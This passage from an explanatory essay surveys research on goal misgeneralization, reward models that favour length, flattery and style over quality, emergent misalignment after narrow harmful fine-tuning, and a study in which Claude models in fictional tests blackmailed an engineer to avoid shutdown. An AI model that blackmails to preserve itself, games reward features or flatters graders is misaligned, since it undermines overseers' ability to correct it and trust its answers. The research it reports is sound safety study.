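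*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both under all its training conditions. If the goals differ enough elsewhere, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one. This result shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler for them or that provide more frequent feedback. For example, agents that had to open chests with keys learned to collect keys even when they had more than they needed.

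The problem still appears in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which includes a game where a mouse can pursue a dish instead of the cheese. Some trained mice remained able to collect the dish when the two goals required different behavior, although the dish had never earned them a reward.

### Rewarding length instead of quality

Developers of language models can't write down a formula for a good answer. They usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the preferred ones. In the standard formula, if r is the score, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

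P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the probability is about 73%. The language model then learns to give answers with high scores.

Reward models often respond to features other than quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five features of style, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds overconfidence, agreement with the user and the order of answers. The latter paper considers cases where several such features each give some evidence of quality, as grass in a photo gives some evidence of a cow. If developers correct the reward model for only one of these features, a language model trained with it can exploit another.

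A classifier that looks for grass doesn't affect where cows stand, but a language model may write longer answers because length raises its score. Training can therefore weaken the link between length and quality that made length useful to the reward model.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much surface features matter to a reward model. The model, which had four billion parameters and was trained in the usual way, chose the better answer in 91.3% of easy pairs but only 41.3% of hard pairs, where surface features are a less reliable guide. Guessing would have given 50%, so the features seem to have misled it.

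The researchers then made versions of the preferred training answers with the same content but plainer formatting, tone and wording. During training, they gave less weight to pairs whose scores depended heavily on these changes. Accuracy on hard pairs rose to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing, and accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. When the researchers measured this dependence only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%. So what the model has already learned partly determines which examples encourage a shortcut.

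Other corrections can worsen the bias they target. In one test in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction for length bias raised the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44, but it made no significant difference in two others.

Some biases come from the graders. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that people tend to reward answers that flatter or agree with them. A reward model that favours flattery may therefore be predicting the graders correctly, and the mistake is to equate what they reward with quality.

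### When narrow training spreads

A learner can also learn a broader rule than its examples require. If developers fine-tune a language model on insecure code or bad medical advice, it may give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Every medical example fits the rule "give bad medical advice", but also the broader rules "give bad advice" and "do harm".

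Some researchers think that bad training gives a model an evil persona, or that different kinds of bad training push its internal activity in one general direction. If so, models may have something like a natural category of bad behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work which found that training produces broad misbehaviour much more easily than narrow misbehaviour. They trained a model on risky financial advice under several schedules for changing the size of its updates. No schedule meaningfully reduced broad misbehaviour for a similar fit to the training data.

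In another experiment, models were trained on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from models losing some of their earlier safety training, rather than from their learning a category of harm.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They represented each prompt by the original model's internal activity and measured its distance from the average training prompt. After the bad training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. For the original models, it was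 −0.07.

Format also mattered when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice. Although the content stayed the same, misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared the directions in which bad training had moved one model's activity. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. If the model had learned one general category of evil, we would expect the medical and code directions to be more alike.

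The correlation with distance should be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best result, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it is. In three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

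In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's subject from its task by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. For instance, a model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in others.

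The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial language. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as one based on the last step in a sequence and one based on the first. They called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither was better. Training on "misaligned" answers for one combination of subject and task still led to "misaligned" answers for others, especially on similar tasks. These answers had no moral content, so a natural category of evil can't explain the spread here.

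Surface features can affect the results of experiments. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model recovered more slowly, and they could misalign it again. Askin and colleagues report that good examples from most tasks restore good behaviour, a result that would be more secure with a similar check on length.

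### Training on reasons

Alignment training raises the same question of how broad a category a model will learn from good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with Anthropic's models. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, they could blackmail an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

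| Added training examples | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. They fit both "refuse this kind of temptation" and "act on these values". Discussing the values supplies information that the actions leave out, much as naming the right number did in the arithmetic experiment by Gao and colleagues. The quality of the reasons also mattered. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of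 how Claude should behave and why).

The advice examples also generalized best to a separate, broader assessment. Direct training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment there, so it may have removed a symptom but not its cause. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them, though the two models also differ in other ways. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although this material didn't resemble the tests.

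Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than "Claude". This looks like an ordinary shortcut. The name had presumably appeared alongside good behaviour in safety training, and the model seems to have relied partly on it.

### What would favour the intended goal

Suppose a language model could learn either to do what its designers want or to do whatever its graders reward. For inductive bias to favour the designers' goal, the model must first be able to represent that goal in a form that can guide its actions. Shared human concepts would make this first step easier.

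The training data must also not count too heavily against the designers' goal. If graders sometimes reward flattery or length by mistake, "whatever the graders reward" fits the data better. The compression model from Marty and colleagues, in which a learner minimises length plus extra bits, shows how much this matters. Suppose the graders make predictable mistakes in 1% of N comparisons, and the designers' goal gives each mistaken choice a probability of only 1/32, which costs 5 bits. If the graders' goal predicts those choices almost perfectly and the two goals otherwise fit equally well, the designers' goal wins only if

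length of graders' goal − length of designers' goal > 0.01 × 5 × N.

With these invented figures, the learner settles on the designers' goal only if it is more than 500 bits shorter than the other goal for 10,000 comparisons, or more than 50,000 bits shorter for a million. More data of the same kind therefore makes this condition harder to meet. Random mistakes would favour neither goal, because neither could predict them.

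If the graders made no predictable mistakes, which goal the model learned would depend only on which had the shorter description. That might be the designers' goal, because a description of what graders reward would have to cover both what they are trying to reward and how their judgement can go wrong in new cases. But a language model has already learned a great deal about how readers react, so its description of "what this reader would approve of" may be very short. Naturalness in Lewis's sense can't determine which description is shorter, because the relevant lengths are those in the model's language.

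Designers can also try to train on cases where the two goals require different behavior, as in the 2% of CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. They could include persuasive answers that experts know are wrong and reward the model for rejecting them. Someone has to be able to tell which answers are wrong, so this is hardest for questions that the graders and experts can't answer.
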